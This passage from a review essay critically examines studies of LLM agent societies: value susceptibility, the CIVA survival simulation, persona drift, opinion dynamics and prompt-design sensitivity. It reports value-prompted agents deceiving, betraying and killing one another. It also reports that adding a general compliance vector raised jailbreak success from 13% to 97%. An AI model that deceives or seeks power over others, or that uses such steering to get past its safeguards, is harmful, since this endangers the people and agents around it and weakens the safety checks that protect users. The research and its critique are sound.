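The researchers repeat this with stronger and weaker pushes and fit a straight line to the results:

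y = βx + c

Here x is the average score of the five peers, y is the score of the agent under test, and c is a constant. The slope β is the agent's susceptibility.

Averaged over all 56 values, β was 0.605 for Gemma3-27B, 0.562 for Qwen3-8B, 0.452 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 0.408 for GPT-4o and 0.325 for Llama-3.3-70B. Among the three models with a published size, the largest, Llama-3.3-70B, was the least susceptible, but the second largest, Gemma3-27B, was the most susceptible, so size alone again predicts little.

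Results varied even more between values than between models. With Qwen3-8B, the average was 0.70 for stimulation and 0.68 for tradition, but only 0.47 for benevolence and 0.42 for universalism. Liu and colleagues suggest that values most people share are harder to shift. That does not explain why hedonism also averaged 0.42, or why social power, the wish to control others, was among the most stable items. Training may be a better explanation, because developers train models to be kind and to avoid domination, which could make their support for benevolence and rejection of social power equally hard to move.

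For one item, preserving one's public image, β was 1.05. A value above 1 would mean amplification at every step, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.73 to 1.44, so the evidence for amplification is weak.

### How far the scores can be trusted

The judge's task is easy because it only decides whether a short answer leans towards yes or no. On 224 answers, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 with those of human annotators and differed from them by 0.8 points on average, which is small compared with the shifts in the experiment.

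The questions are less reliable. Human annotators agreed with the intended direction of 87% of the questions they checked. One of the four examples in the paper treats a "yes" to "Do you feel the need to control others?" as a rejection of social power, which looks backwards. When the researchers wrote five new questions for each value, the new ranking of the 56 values correlated with the original at only 0.60. Differences between models and between broad groups of values are therefore more reliable than the rank of any single value.

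A high β also does not show that the peers' values persuaded the agent, because the standard prompt invites a change by instructing it to examine the other agents' answers and then give an "updated" one. When Liu and colleagues tested personas with different degrees of openness, β generally rose with openness, though by very different amounts for different values. But the high-openness prompt instructs the agent to side with a coherent majority unless the facts strongly conflict, and the low-openness prompt instructs it to give the others little weight. Much of this effect therefore comes from agents following their prompts.

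To test whether agents were merely yielding to confident language, the researchers ran a control in which the peers were assertive but had no instructions about values. The agent's score varied over a range of 1.9 points in this control, compared with 6.1 points when the peers pushed a value, so confident tone accounts for at most about a third of the movement. This control does not show whether the agent finds a value appealing or copies whatever answer it reads. Testing that would require peers who push an equally strong view on something unrelated to values.

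Liu and colleagues found that susceptibility rose when the five peers spoke from different countries and specialisms, even though the peers' average score stayed about the same. The peers all pushed the same value, and their varied backgrounds probably made them look like independent sources. *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, by Huang, Zhao and colleagues, reports that diverse values made agent communities more stable. This need not conflict with Liu and colleagues' result, because Huang and colleagues varied the values themselves, so that agents faced opposing pressures.

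### From one agent to a network

System susceptibility measures how much pushing one or more agents affects a whole network. Liu and colleagues take the absolute change in each output agent's score, divide it by the size of the push, and average over the output agents. If a push of 8 points lowers the score of the only output agent from 8 to 6, system susceptibility is 2/8 = 0.25.

A simple calculation links the two measures. Suppose that agents stand in layers, each agent reads everyone in the layer before, and the researchers push the whole first layer. If every later layer passes on a fraction β of the shift, three layers pass on β³:

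| Susceptibility β | Share of the shift left after three layers |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 94% |
| 0.59 | 21% |
| 0.28 | 2% |

These percentages are illustrative, not measured. Liu and colleagues ran such a network with five agents per layer and three values with these susceptibilities. The most susceptible value kept most of its shift, which faded slowly, while the least susceptible one returned close to its baseline within the first rounds. This order matches the calculation, but Liu and colleagues show the decay only as curves and do not compare it with powers of β.

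Their other tests suggest that β alone is a poor predictor. Across six values, the rank correlation between β (estimated from the new questions) and average system susceptibility was 0.54, which is not statistically significant with so few values. A formula that combined β with an agent's position in the network explained only 12% of the variation across 144 combinations of value, topology and position. In star networks, the formula's predictions correlated negatively with the results (−0.23).

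Topology still had some consistent effects. A push had more influence when it entered at a central agent or could reach more of the output agents. It had less influence on an agent that also read many unaffected peers. For example, if one of five peers moves by 5 points, their average moves by 1 point, and an agent with β = 0.56 moves by 0.56 points. The networks differed in size, from 4 to 11 agents, so their overall scores do not show which topology is safest. Averages can also hide local failures, since in a further set of 60 combinations, the most affected output agent moved by 0.20 of the push on average, twice the mean for all output agents.

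A more realistic task produced much less decay than the calculation predicts. Three Qwen3-8B agents wrote opinion pieces on topics such as remote work: a planner made an outline, a drafter wrote the text, and a reviser polished it. Only the planner had an instruction to favour a value. A judge then scored each stage from 1 to 7:

| Value | β | Without the instruction | Planner | Drafter | Reviser |
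|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detachment from worldly concerns | 0.99 | 3.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 6.89 |
| National security | 0.81 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

With β = 0.81, two later agents should keep about 66% of the shift in support for national security, but they kept all of it. Some decay may be invisible because the scores were at the top of the scale, but the division of labour is probably more important. The drafter had to write from the planner's outline, and the reviser had instructions not to add claims. An agent that does either job faithfully will pass on the values in its input, even if it would hold firmly to its own view when asked directly.

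### Values in action

ValueFlow mostly measures what agents say they support, which is a weak guide to what they do. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared the stated values of six language models with the actions they chose in various cultural and social situations, and found that the two often did not match. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found a similar gap in ten newer models. An agent's questionnaire answers may therefore shift with little change in its conduct, or the reverse.

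Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, measure conduct directly. Their simulation, CIVA (Community of Interactive and Value-influenced Agents), starts with 25 GPT-4o agents in a town with three factories. Each agent begins with 7 to 9 units of cash and must spend about one unit a day to stay alive, so it can last roughly a week without income. Each day has four steps:

1. The agent reads its situation and its summaries of the last three days, and writes down its thoughts.
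2. It exchanges short messages with agents it can see.
3. It chooses a main action: work at a factory, explore the town, pay to bring a new resident into the community, or do nothing. It may also give cash to another agent, attack one, or propose that its factory take over another.
4. The software pays wages, removes agents that have run out of cash, and asks the survivors to summarise the day.

A paragraph in the prompt sets the agent's values. For each of Schwartz's ten basic values, one version tells the agent to hold the value and another to reject it. Zhang and colleagues describe the second version as removing the value, but it also gives the agent other priorities. An agent without benevolence is told that it acts "with indifference toward others' needs" and focuses on its own advantage. An agent without power is told that it values equality and fairness, which belong to universalism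 in Schwartz's theory.

The prompts changed the target values strongly but unevenly. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 6, GPT-4o already scored 5.5 for benevolence without any value prompt. Telling it to be benevolent raised the score to 5.9, and telling it to reject benevolence lowered it to 1.2. Only about half of the changes in related values were in the direction Schwartz's theory predicts, roughly the share expected by chance. The experiments therefore do not cleanly isolate one value at a time.

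### Which values affected survival

The main outcome is the average population over the run, divided by the starting population. If 25 agents are alive for the first half of a run and 10 for the second, the score is 0.7. The software counts the survivors, so this result does not depend on an LLM judge.

Zhang and colleagues first gave all agents the same value prompt and ran each condition three times. Communities that rejected benevolence or security collapsed quickly, while those that held either value remained stable. Emphasising power or stimulation kept the population low. Emphasising tradition also reduced it, whereas rejecting tradition produced a brief boom before the population settled. Conformity made almost no difference.

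To measure how close communities were to collapse, the researchers started them with 3 to 33 agents, gave half the agents in some communities a value prompt, and estimated how the population changed at each size. Communities without value prompts tended to return to a high population, but tended to die out if they fell below a lower threshold. The gap between that population and the threshold was 19.0 agents. It fell to 5.4 when half the agents rejected benevolence and to 11.2 when half rejected power, and rose to 21.4 when half rejected tradition. A community with many agents who reject benevolence can therefore lose far fewer members before it collapses.

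Surprisingly, valuing power and rejecting it both did harm. In the logs, agents that rejected power gave one another gifts and enforced equality but did little to expand the community. Valuing tradition made agents slow to accept newcomers. These explanations come from selected examples, so they are less certain than the population counts.

The effects went in broadly the same direction with Mistral Medium 3, although the population levels and thresholds differed. In three runs with 100 GPT-4o agents, the population again grew with benevolence and declined without it. Behaviour can still vary considerably between models in the same environment. In another survival simulation, from *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini agents stopped moving once they had plenty of energy, while GPT-4o agents continued to explore.

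### Tipping points

Zhang and colleagues then varied the share of agents with a value prompt. They report an abrupt change in survival when about 25% of agents rejected benevolence, and another when about 75% emphasised power. In most other conditions, the sharpest change came at around 50%.

The data support a nonlinear effect but are too coarse to locate these thresholds. The researchers tested only 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, with three runs of 15 agents at each level. Each percentage was also the probability that an agent received the prompt, so at 25% one run might easily contain two such agents and another five. In a second description of the same experiment, Zhang and colleagues put the threshold for benevolence at about 50% and say that survival with power was already close to zero at that level.

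Thresholds also vary widely in other experiments. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) let agents settle on a shared name for something, then added a committed minority that always used another name. The share needed to convert the whole population ranged from 2% with Llama-3-70B to 67% with Llama-2-70B, and a more popular name was harder to displace. The minority there converts other agents through persuasion or imitation, whereas a minority in CIVA can destroy the community without changing anyone's values.

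Suppose that 4 of 15 agents each attack one of the others every day and succeed half the time. They kill two agents a day, so the other 11 are dead within six days. This assumes constant odds, although attackers become stronger with each success. About a quarter of the population can therefore cause a rapid collapse even if nobody else behaves differently.

### Deception and power-seeking

GPT-5 read the logs in three-day pieces and counted seven kinds of behaviour, including betrayal, deception and power-seeking. The more agents emphasised power, the more often they betrayed and deceived others, with a correlation of 0.87 in both cases. In one log, an agent that emphasised power invited another to join "a guaranteed attack" on a third, then attacked the agent it had invited. Agents that rejected benevolence also deceived others. One sent friendly messages to a weaker agent to make it less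 wary before an attack.

Zhang and colleagues checked 30 of the labelled pieces by hand and found no errors, but with a sample this small, almost a tenth of all the pieces could still contain errors. GPT-5 and GPT-4o come from the same company, so they may make the same errors.

GPT-5's instructions define cooperation to include joint attacks, so the surprising finding that power promotes cooperation (a correlation of 0.67) may partly reflect agents that teamed up to kill others. The instructions also list factory takeovers as an example of power-seeking, although under CIVA's rules takeovers can help the whole community survive.

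### How much follows from the rules of survival

The three factories can produce at most 25 units a day between them, which is what 25 agents need on average. They never reach this maximum, because a factory with n workers runs at an efficiency of

1 / (1 + e^(−0.3(n − 6))).

If the agents divide evenly among the three factories, efficiency is 67% and total output is about 17 units. Savings cover the shortfall at first, but the community must then shrink or reorganise. If one factory took over the other two and employed everyone, output would rise to 24.9 units. Communities in CIVA are therefore under pressure from the first day, whatever their values.

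The rules also make attacks attractive. The chance of success depends only on the difference in cash. It is 50% when the two agents are equally rich and 88% when the attacker has two units more. The winner takes all the victim's cash, and the victim disappears. An attacker loses nothing if the attack fails. Eliminating a coworker also raises the attacker's wage slightly, because workers share a factory's output equally and each worker's share falls as more join. In a factory with a capacity of 10 units, eight workers earn 0.81 units each and seven earn 0.82.

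Every successful attack thus directly lowers the main outcome. If rejecting benevolence makes agents attack more, survival has to fall unless something else compensates. The experiment establishes that a short value prompt makes GPT-4o agents attack one another. But the link from attacks to collapse is largely built into the simulation, which has no police, courts or fines and lets failed attackers keep their cash.

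Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that scarcity makes benevolence more important, and note that the environment was the same in every condition. The comparison between values is therefore fair within CIVA, but it does not show that the same values would matter elsewhere. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents shared a renewable resource, and prompts made them altruistic or selfish. Altruistic groups survived longest when the resource was scarce, but mixed groups did better when it was plentiful. Smaller models exhausted a scarce resource early whatever their instructions, so survival also depended on competence. Running CIVA with a penalty for attacks, or with output that exceeds need, would show how far the importance of benevolence depends on CIVA's rules.

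### Whether a prompted value is only an instruction

Zhang and colleagues say the behaviours in CIVA emerged autonomously because they changed only the agents' values and assigned no roles, but their prompt gives reason to doubt this. In it, they instructed every agent to stay fully in character and, in capital letters, not to act out of character. They also explained that more cash makes it easier to defeat others, and one of their sample messages proposed a joint attack. An agent told that it disregards the well-being of others may attack simply because it is playing the part.

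Evidence from the internal activity of language models suggests that a model prompted to prioritise a value is partly expressing that value and partly obeying the instruction. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared answers from models with and without such an instruction. For each group, they subtracted the model's average internal activity during answers that did not express the value from its average during answers that did. The difference is a "value vector", which researchers can add to the model's activity as it writes to make it express the value more.

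The prompted vector for a value partly overlapped with the unprompted one, which represents the model's own expression of that value. With Qwen2.5-7B, adding the unprompted vector raised questionnaire scores by 1.74 points on a six-point scale, and adding the prompted one raised them by 2.21. After Han and colleagues removed the overlap, the unprompted vector raised scores by 0.47 points and the prompted one by 1.62, which was most of its original effect. In free-form answers, each vector kept about half its effect after the overlap was removed.

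The extra part of the prompted vectors was similar for all ten values, which suggests it represents something more general than any single value. Adding this common pattern to Llama-3.1-8B raised the success rate of prompts designed to obtain harmful answers from 13% to 97% on one benchmark. A value prompt therefore seems to activate a general tendency to comply as well as the value itself. The models in this study were much smaller than those in CIVA, and the balance between the two effects may differ in GPT-4o.

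The same study also offers some support for CIVA. Han and colleagues tested the vectors on a benchmark of text-based games that measures harmful and power-seeking choices. Adding the vector for power increased both kinds of choice, and adding the one for benevolence reduced both. No prompt told the model to hold either value, so values can influence behavior without an instruction, and in the direction that CIVA suggests.

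How much the objection matters depends on what a researcher wants to learn. In a social simulation, agents are supposed to obey their personas, and CIVA shows that doing so can have drastic consequences. Operators who deploy agents should take the result seriously too, since a few sentences in a prompt were enough to turn cooperative agents into predators. But CIVA cannot show what would happen if training rather than a prompt had made a model less benevolent. Researchers could test this by repeating the simulation with value vectors or retrained models and leaving out the instruction to stay in character.

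## Simulated people compared with survey data, and how results depend on design

Researchers wrote the value prompts in ValueFlow and CIVA themselves. To simulate a real population, agents have to express the values of particular people, which researchers can check against survey answers. One 2026 study built personas from survey respondents and found that many agents expressed the wrong values at the start and changed little afterwards. Another gave agents firm opinions and found that discussion weakened them in some models but not in others. These results differ partly because the studies were designed differently, and other work shows that design choices can completely change a simulation's outcome.

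### Personas from the World Values Survey

In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury created 1,238 personas from people who had answered the survey's seventh wave. Each persona had a 100-word biography, with details such as age, country, job and religion, and a position on the traditional–secular and survival–self-expression axes. The researchers worked out these positions from the real person's answers to ten questions and sorted them into three levels (either pole or the middle). They also randomly gave each persona a communication style that set how persuasive and how open to other views it was.

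The agents talked in pairs about 15 topics related to their occupations, such as irrigation limits for farmers or changes to the retirement age. Before each reply of up to 30 words, an agent estimated its partner's values and decided whether to adapt or defend its position. After each conversation, the software added a summary, including any change of stance, to the agent's later prompts. The study covered three models and 3,895 conversations, about six per agent.

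An LLM judge, Gemini-3-Flash, then read each agent's conversations and rated its values on a five-point scale for each axis, such as from strongly traditional through balanced to strongly secular. It gave one rating for the first two conversations and another for the whole history. A difference between the two counted as drift. Under the strict scheme, an agent with a traditional persona was faithful if the judge rated its first two conversations strongly or somewhat traditional. The lenient scheme also accepted "balanced".

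| Model | Faithful at the start, strict | Faithful at the start, lenient | Later drift, strict | Later drift, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

More than 50% of personas initially failed according to the paper's abstract, and nearly 50% according to its introduction. The table implies 48% to 68%, depending on the model and scheme. These figures are rough because the judge agreed only moderately with two human annotators on a sample of 40 conversations (α = 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It agreed much more with one annotator (0.67) than with the other (0.35), so the annotators also read values differently in the same conversation.

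### The disappearance of moderates

Personas in the middle of an axis failed most often. On the survival axis, the odds of failure for personas with survival values were 4% to 14% of the odds for moderate personas, depending on the model. The scoring may explain part of this gap, because a persona at one pole can match two or three of the judge's five labels, while a moderate one can presumably match only "balanced".

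These failures changed the make-up of the simulated population:

| | Moderate on both axes | Traditional with survival values |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned from the survey | 19.8% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4o, final | 13.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, final | 7.7% | 37.2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, final | 6.6% | 39.2% |

Atif and colleagues attribute this distortion to repeated interaction. But since at most 6.4% of agents drifted after their first two conversations, most of the distortion must have been present from the start.

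The direction is surprising because earlier studies found that language models lean towards liberal, Western views. The choice of topics may explain it. Most topics concern jobs, prices or benefits, so even a moderate person would talk a lot about economic security, and the judge could mistake this for a commitment to survival values. Asking the agents the survey's own ten questions would show whether their values had changed or only their subject matter.

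A persuasive communication style also multiplied the odds of failure by three to five, possibly because an agent trying to win an argument uses whatever reasons seem most convincing, even ones its character would not believe.

### Removing demographic details

The researchers repeated the simulation with 82 personas that had assigned values but no demographic details. Strict faithfulness rose from 44% in the main study to 71% for GPT-4o, from 45% to 68% for Gemini, and from 32% to 39% for Gemma. Demographic details may therefore interfere with the assigned values, for example if a model stereotypes a persona by country or religion and gives the stereotype more weight than the stated value.

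The comparison probably overstates this effect, because the two groups of personas differ. The researchers chose the 82 to cover all combinations of values evenly, so that group should include fewer people who are moderate on both axes, and moderates fail most often. A fair test would compare the same 82 personas with and without their biographies. The samples are also small, so Gemma's gain of seven points could easily be chance. GPT-4o's drift rose slightly, from 1.9% to 3.7%, but the higher figure represents only three of the 82 agents.

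### Opinions with and without discussion

In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026), ten agents, all running on the same model, discussed government subsidies for electric vehicles for 20 rounds. In each round, every agent read everyone's previous statements, wrote a new one, and then rated six claims from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Three claims favoured subsidies and three opposed them.

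The software converts these ratings into an opinion between −1 (against subsidies) and +1 (in favour). It reverses the ratings for the three opposing claims, averages all six with fixed weights and rescales the result. An agent that gives a 6 to every favourable claim and a 2 to every opposing one scores +0.67. An agent that agrees with everything scores zero, so a general tendency to agree does not count as support.

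In the main test of commitment, five personas strongly supported subsidies and five strongly opposed them. The researchers compared discussion with a control in which the agents answered the questionnaire 20 times and saw their own earlier opinions, but did not write or read any statements. In the table, movement is the average distance between an agent's assigned and final opinions, and spread is the standard deviation of the final opinions.

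| Model | Kept its side, with discussion | Movement, with / without discussion | Final spread, with / without discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.16 / 0.19 | 0.75 / 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 0.17 / 0.11 | 0.71 / 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 0.24 / 0.08 | 0.50 / 0.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 0.33 / 0.16 | 0.39 / 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 0.51 / 0.26 | 0.18 / 0.41 |

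Every agent in all five models kept its side when there was no discussion, but 40% of the Claude Opus 5 agents lost theirs when there was. Half of these crossed to the other side, and the rest presumably ended at exactly zero, which the measure also counts as losing a side. The GPT-4.1 agents stayed in two camps, and the camp in favour of subsidies became more extreme, moving from +0.67 to +0.91.

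Discussion was responsible for only part of the movement, since the Claude Opus 5 agents still moved half as far without it. The control removes both reading other agents' statements and writing one's own, so it cannot show which had the larger effect. Each result comes from only three to five runs of ten agents.

The no-discussion control matters even more for less committed personas. In another set of runs, ten agents began with opinions spread evenly from −0.8 to +0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.47. Among Claude Opus 5 agents, the standard deviation fell to 0.16 after 20 rounds of discussion and to 0.14 without discussion. The agents converged on their own, which would have looked like persuasion in a study without a control. Among GPT-4.1 agents, the standard deviation rose to 0.60 without discussion and fell to 0.34 with it.

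Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also let agents choose which peers to take seriously. GPT-4.1 agents mostly chose peers with similar opinions, which preserved their disagreements, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 agents showed no such preference. But when all agents started with a neutral opinion, no population split into camps.

### Opinion models fitted to the discussions

The researchers fitted several mathematical models to the discussions among the less committed agents. They chose between them with a score that rewards accurate predictions and penalises extra parameters. For GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the best was the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which agents stay partly attached to their starting view. If all peers have equal weight, it can be written as

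x(t+1) = (1 − λ)x(0) + λ[βx(t) + (1 − β)m(t)].

Here x is the agent's opinion and m is the average opinion of its peers. The most natural reading of the published parameters is that β is the weight an agent keeps on its own current opinion and λ is again its openness to influence. For Claude Opus 5, the estimates are β = 0.60 and λ = 0.87. For GPT-4.1, both are 0.92. If an agent starts at +0.6 while its peers average −0.2, one round would move a Claude Opus 5 agent to +0.32 and a GPT-4.1 agent to +0.54.

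Other language models needed different equations. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents drifted towards a common position slightly against subsidies (−0.29), covering about a tenth of the remaining distance each round. The best equation for Claude Sonnet 5 agents included a pull towards the extremes. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, the leading equations fitted about equally well.

These equations are more accurate for groups that converged than for groups that stayed divided. Given only the starting opinions, the fitted model for Claude Opus 5 predicted later opinions with a typical error of 0.13, compared with 0.35 when assuming that opinions stay the same. For GPT-4.1, the errors were 0.20 and 0.26. A good fit also does not show what caused the convergence. In the equation for Claude Opus 5, peer influence produces the convergence, but the same convergence occurred without it.

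The ranking of language models by final disagreement was similar for a second issue, a four-day working week (rank correlation 0.83). The best equation was less stable. Claude Sonnet 5 no longer showed a pull towards the extremes on this issue, while Gemini 3.7 Flash now did. Claims that a language model tends towards agreement or division are therefore safer than claims that it follows a particular equation.

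### Why one study found little drift and the other found much

At most 6.4% of the survey-based agents drifted, while 40% of the Claude Opus 5 agents did not keep their side in the subsidy debate. The two studies differ in what agents read, what researchers measured and which models they used.

An agent in the survey simulation read about 30 short messages from about six partners with varied views. In the subsidy debate, each agent read nine other agents' statements in every round, roughly 180 in all, on a single question. The survey agents' instructions also discouraged drift by stating that stances may shift in conversation but that values are "deeply ingrained" and need repeated engagement to change.

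The measures differ just as much. A person's opinion on a subsidy can change while their broader values stay the same. In the subsidy debate, researchers compared final opinions with assigned ones on a continuous scale. In the survey simulation, neither a failure in the first two conversations nor a later change from "strongly" to "somewhat" traditional counted as drift. The judge also rated the first two conversations and the whole history in a single answer, which probably encouraged consistent ratings. Each agent had about six conversations, so the first two also made up roughly a third of the whole history.

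Finally, the two studies have no model in common. In the subsidy debate, the models most similar to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which kept every committed persona on its side. The results may therefore be compatible, with low drift in some model families and high drift in others. Running Claude Opus 5 in the survey simulation would test this directly. Neither study supports a general drift rate for language-model agents. Susceptibility also varied by model in ValueFlow.

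### How the layout of a persona changed cooperation

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested design choices that, unlike the choice of model, most researchers would consider interchangeable. Two agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each agent earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 point if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 points and the other earned none.

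Both agents had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. The researchers wrote the persona as a short paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times. Switching from the paragraph to the list reduced cooperation by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2 but changed it by about 1 point with DeepSeek-V3.2.

The follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), gives slightly different figures. With GPT-5.2, cooperation fell 75.2 points, from 98.2% to 23.0%. For each part of the prompt, the table shows the largest difference between any two versions, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

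| Model | Persona layout | Wording of the game's rules | Presentation of past rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2* | 19.3* | 6.2* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7* | 3.3* | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0* | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.7* | 8.8* | 1.0 |

DeepSeek's 7.7 is the largest difference among three layouts, while the earlier figure of 1 point compares only the paragraph with the list, so the two figures do not necessarily conflict.

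The versions differ in slightly more than layout. In the paragraph, the agent must gain an advantage "while staying competitive", whereas in the list, "Stay strategic and competitive" is a separate instruction. The persona is also ambiguous, since maximising long-term payoff favours cooperation and seeking an advantage favours defection. A small change in emphasis could determine which goal the agent follows, and a persona with one clear goal might be less sensitive to such changes. But researchers often write personas like this one, and nothing in the persona shows which of the two cooperation rates is correct.

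### When interaction enlarges a small difference

Ye and colleagues also had agents play against four simple programs, which always cooperate, always defect, choose at random, or copy the agent's previous move (Tit-for-Tat). With GPT-5.2, changing the paragraph to a list shifted cooperation by an average of 27 points against these programs and by 75 points when two agents played each other. The effect was also larger between two agents with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it was about 9 points smaller with DeepSeek.

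Two agents can respond to each other's defections, which probably explains much of the increase. However, the number of players with the new persona also changes, from one against a program to two when agents play each other. Of the four programs, only Tit-for-Tat reacts to what the agent does, so a comparison with it alone would be a better test of amplification.

The researchers found similar effects in a simulated social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation. When they changed GPT-5.2 personas from lists to prose, agents chose the same type of action, such as posting or replying, in 99.7% of matched cases, but the same person to interact with in only 55.1%. Some of these differences would occur between any two runs, because agents see different posts once the runs diverge. Interactions between agents with different opinions also rose by about 5 points on average over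 30 pairs of runs, which is better evidence of a real effect and made the network less of an echo chamber.

The two papers also differ on which network features matter for GPT-5.2. In the first, showing agents more posts strengthened the echo chamber, while changing how often agents were active had no significant effect. The second found the opposite on both points. The settings or statistical tests may have differed, but this is a clear example of the problem the papers describe.

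Ye and colleagues propose that researchers state a claim, list the design choices it could depend on, vary those choices, and then limit the claim to the conditions under which it held. A result that depends on a design choice is not always flawed. For example, an echo chamber that appears only when simulated people begin with like-minded friends may be a finding about echo chambers, but one that appears only when personas are written in bullet points is a product of the prompt.

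### Six rules for a valid simulation

Some designs produce the expected result because the prompt contains instructions to produce it. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) sets out six requirements for studies that use agents to draw conclusions about people. Its September 2026 version applies them to 576 simulations from 350 papers. The percentages it reports exclude simulations with too little information to judge.

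| Principle | Requirement | Simulations that comply |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have different backgrounds, personalities or values | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update information over time | 83.5% |
| Minimal-Control | Instructions do not push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents cannot tell which experiment they are in | 37.7% |
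| Realism | Researchers compare results with data on people, not only with theory | 36.1% |

At least 91.1% of the simulations broke one or more of these principles, and only 14 (2.4%) satisfied all six.

To test whether models are unaware of a simulation's purpose, the researchers gave six recent models the instructions from each simulation and asked them to infer what it was for. The models inferred it correctly in 65.2% of cases. A model can therefore recognise an experiment when asked, but an agent in the middle of a simulation may not think about it. As a possible solution, the paper suggests using models trained only on historical texts, which would not describe later experiments.

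The results for minimal control depend heavily on the judge. Gemini-3.7-Flash rated the instructions acceptable in 73.1% of simulations and GPT-5.6 in 28.0%. On a small sample, the models' ratings agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers on average. The models flagged personality descriptions more often than people did, even though the profile principle encourages such descriptions. A prompt may also give agents a trait if the study examines how people with that trait behave, as CIVA does.

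### What happened when researchers reran five simulations

The PIMMUR researchers then repeated five published simulations with changes intended to satisfy the principles.

In the fake news simulation, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits existing beliefs. Without this instruction, the share of agents that believed the false story at the end fell from 56.1% to 32.8%. A 16-point difference remained when the researchers reworded the prompts.

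According to the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory of social balance, people avoid situations in which two of their friends are enemies. In the original experiment, agents saw labels for everyone's relationships. In the new version, they had to infer the relationships from conversation, and the share of balanced groups of three fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. Many agents stayed friends with two agents who were enemies. Giving agents different profiles and hiding the purpose of the experiment accounted for most of the change, while interaction alone had little effect. Even the original result may not show a preference for balance, because if all relationships are mutual and random, five of the eight possible combinations (62.5%) count as balanced.

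In a telephone game, agents passed a message along a chain. The meaning changed faster when the researchers removed an instruction to be as accurate as possible. They found no significant difference between chains without this instruction and chains told to be inaccurate, and conclude that the original accuracy came from the instruction. However, the chains without the instruction had an estimated difference from the inaccurate chains about four times as large as their difference from the accurate ones, though less certain. Agents without the instruction may still have been fairly accurate.

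The original herding experiment showed a single agent how many others had chosen each answer. In the new version, agents discussed the question. Herding was weaker in conversation but did not disappear. The odds that the tested agent changed its answer were 1.54 times as high in the original design. The music market of Hashemi and colleagues also displayed counts, but these came from other agents' choices.

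New agents joined a network and chose friends. In the original version, they saw how many friends everyone had, while in the new version they talked to one another first. In both versions, a few agents had many friends and many had only a few, as in real networks.

The paper concludes that reported group behaviour often vanishes or reverses under the principles, but the reruns support a more moderate conclusion, since one result survived and most of the others became weaker. The five studies are also not a representative sample, because the researchers chose studies that had released their code and broke the rule on minimal control or unawareness. Nobody knows how many of the 576 simulations would change. Still, the fake-news case shows that one sentence in a prompt can produce much of the behaviour that a study reports as spontaneous.

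### Societies that are too agreeable

Agents can also behave unrealistically when no prompt tells them to. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, put eight models into simulated chatrooms and compared their conversations with two collections of human chats. The agents repeated one another more than people did, used fewer words of disagreement and were more positive in tone. Opening topics also dominated their conversations for longer. If the first speaker mentioned a park, for instance, the others kept talking about picnics and relaxing there.

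The characters that models invented also had an unrealistic mix of jobs. Professionals make up about 10% of the world's workers but between 27% and 62% of the invented characters, depending on the model. Farm workers and people in elementary occupations, such as cleaners and labourers, make up 40% of real workers but at most 6.4% of the characters. Professionals also account for 52% of the occupations mentioned in books, so the models may have learned the imbalance from their training texts.

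In tests with Llama 3.1 8B and up to 32 participants, tone became steadily more positive as groups grew beyond five members. Agents may reinforce one another's politeness, much as they can reinforce an error. Training on human feedback may also contribute, since people preferred more positive answers in two datasets of the kind developers use for such training. This evidence is only correlational, because the researchers did not train models with and without these data.

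The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner were closer to people. o3's tone did not differ significantly from the human tone in one of the two human datasets. Hashemi and colleagues also found less herding in reasoning models, which suggests that reasoning may weaken several kinds of conformity.

The human chats were between pairs of paid strangers, who had little reason to argue. People in a real political dispute would probably be less polite, so the models may differ more from them than from the people in these chats. The agents also had nothing at stake. Incentives and instructions can override their default agreeableness, as the attacks in CIVA showed.

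Agents also tend to produce too little variation. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared simulations on fixed networks with human experiments and found that, for both models examined, cooperation varied much more among the human groups. A simulation can match the average outcome and still underestimate how often a group does unusually well or badly. In the survey simulation, GPT-4o agents had more similar conversational styles than people in a set of human debates, but Gemma agents were more varied.

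### The case for simulation

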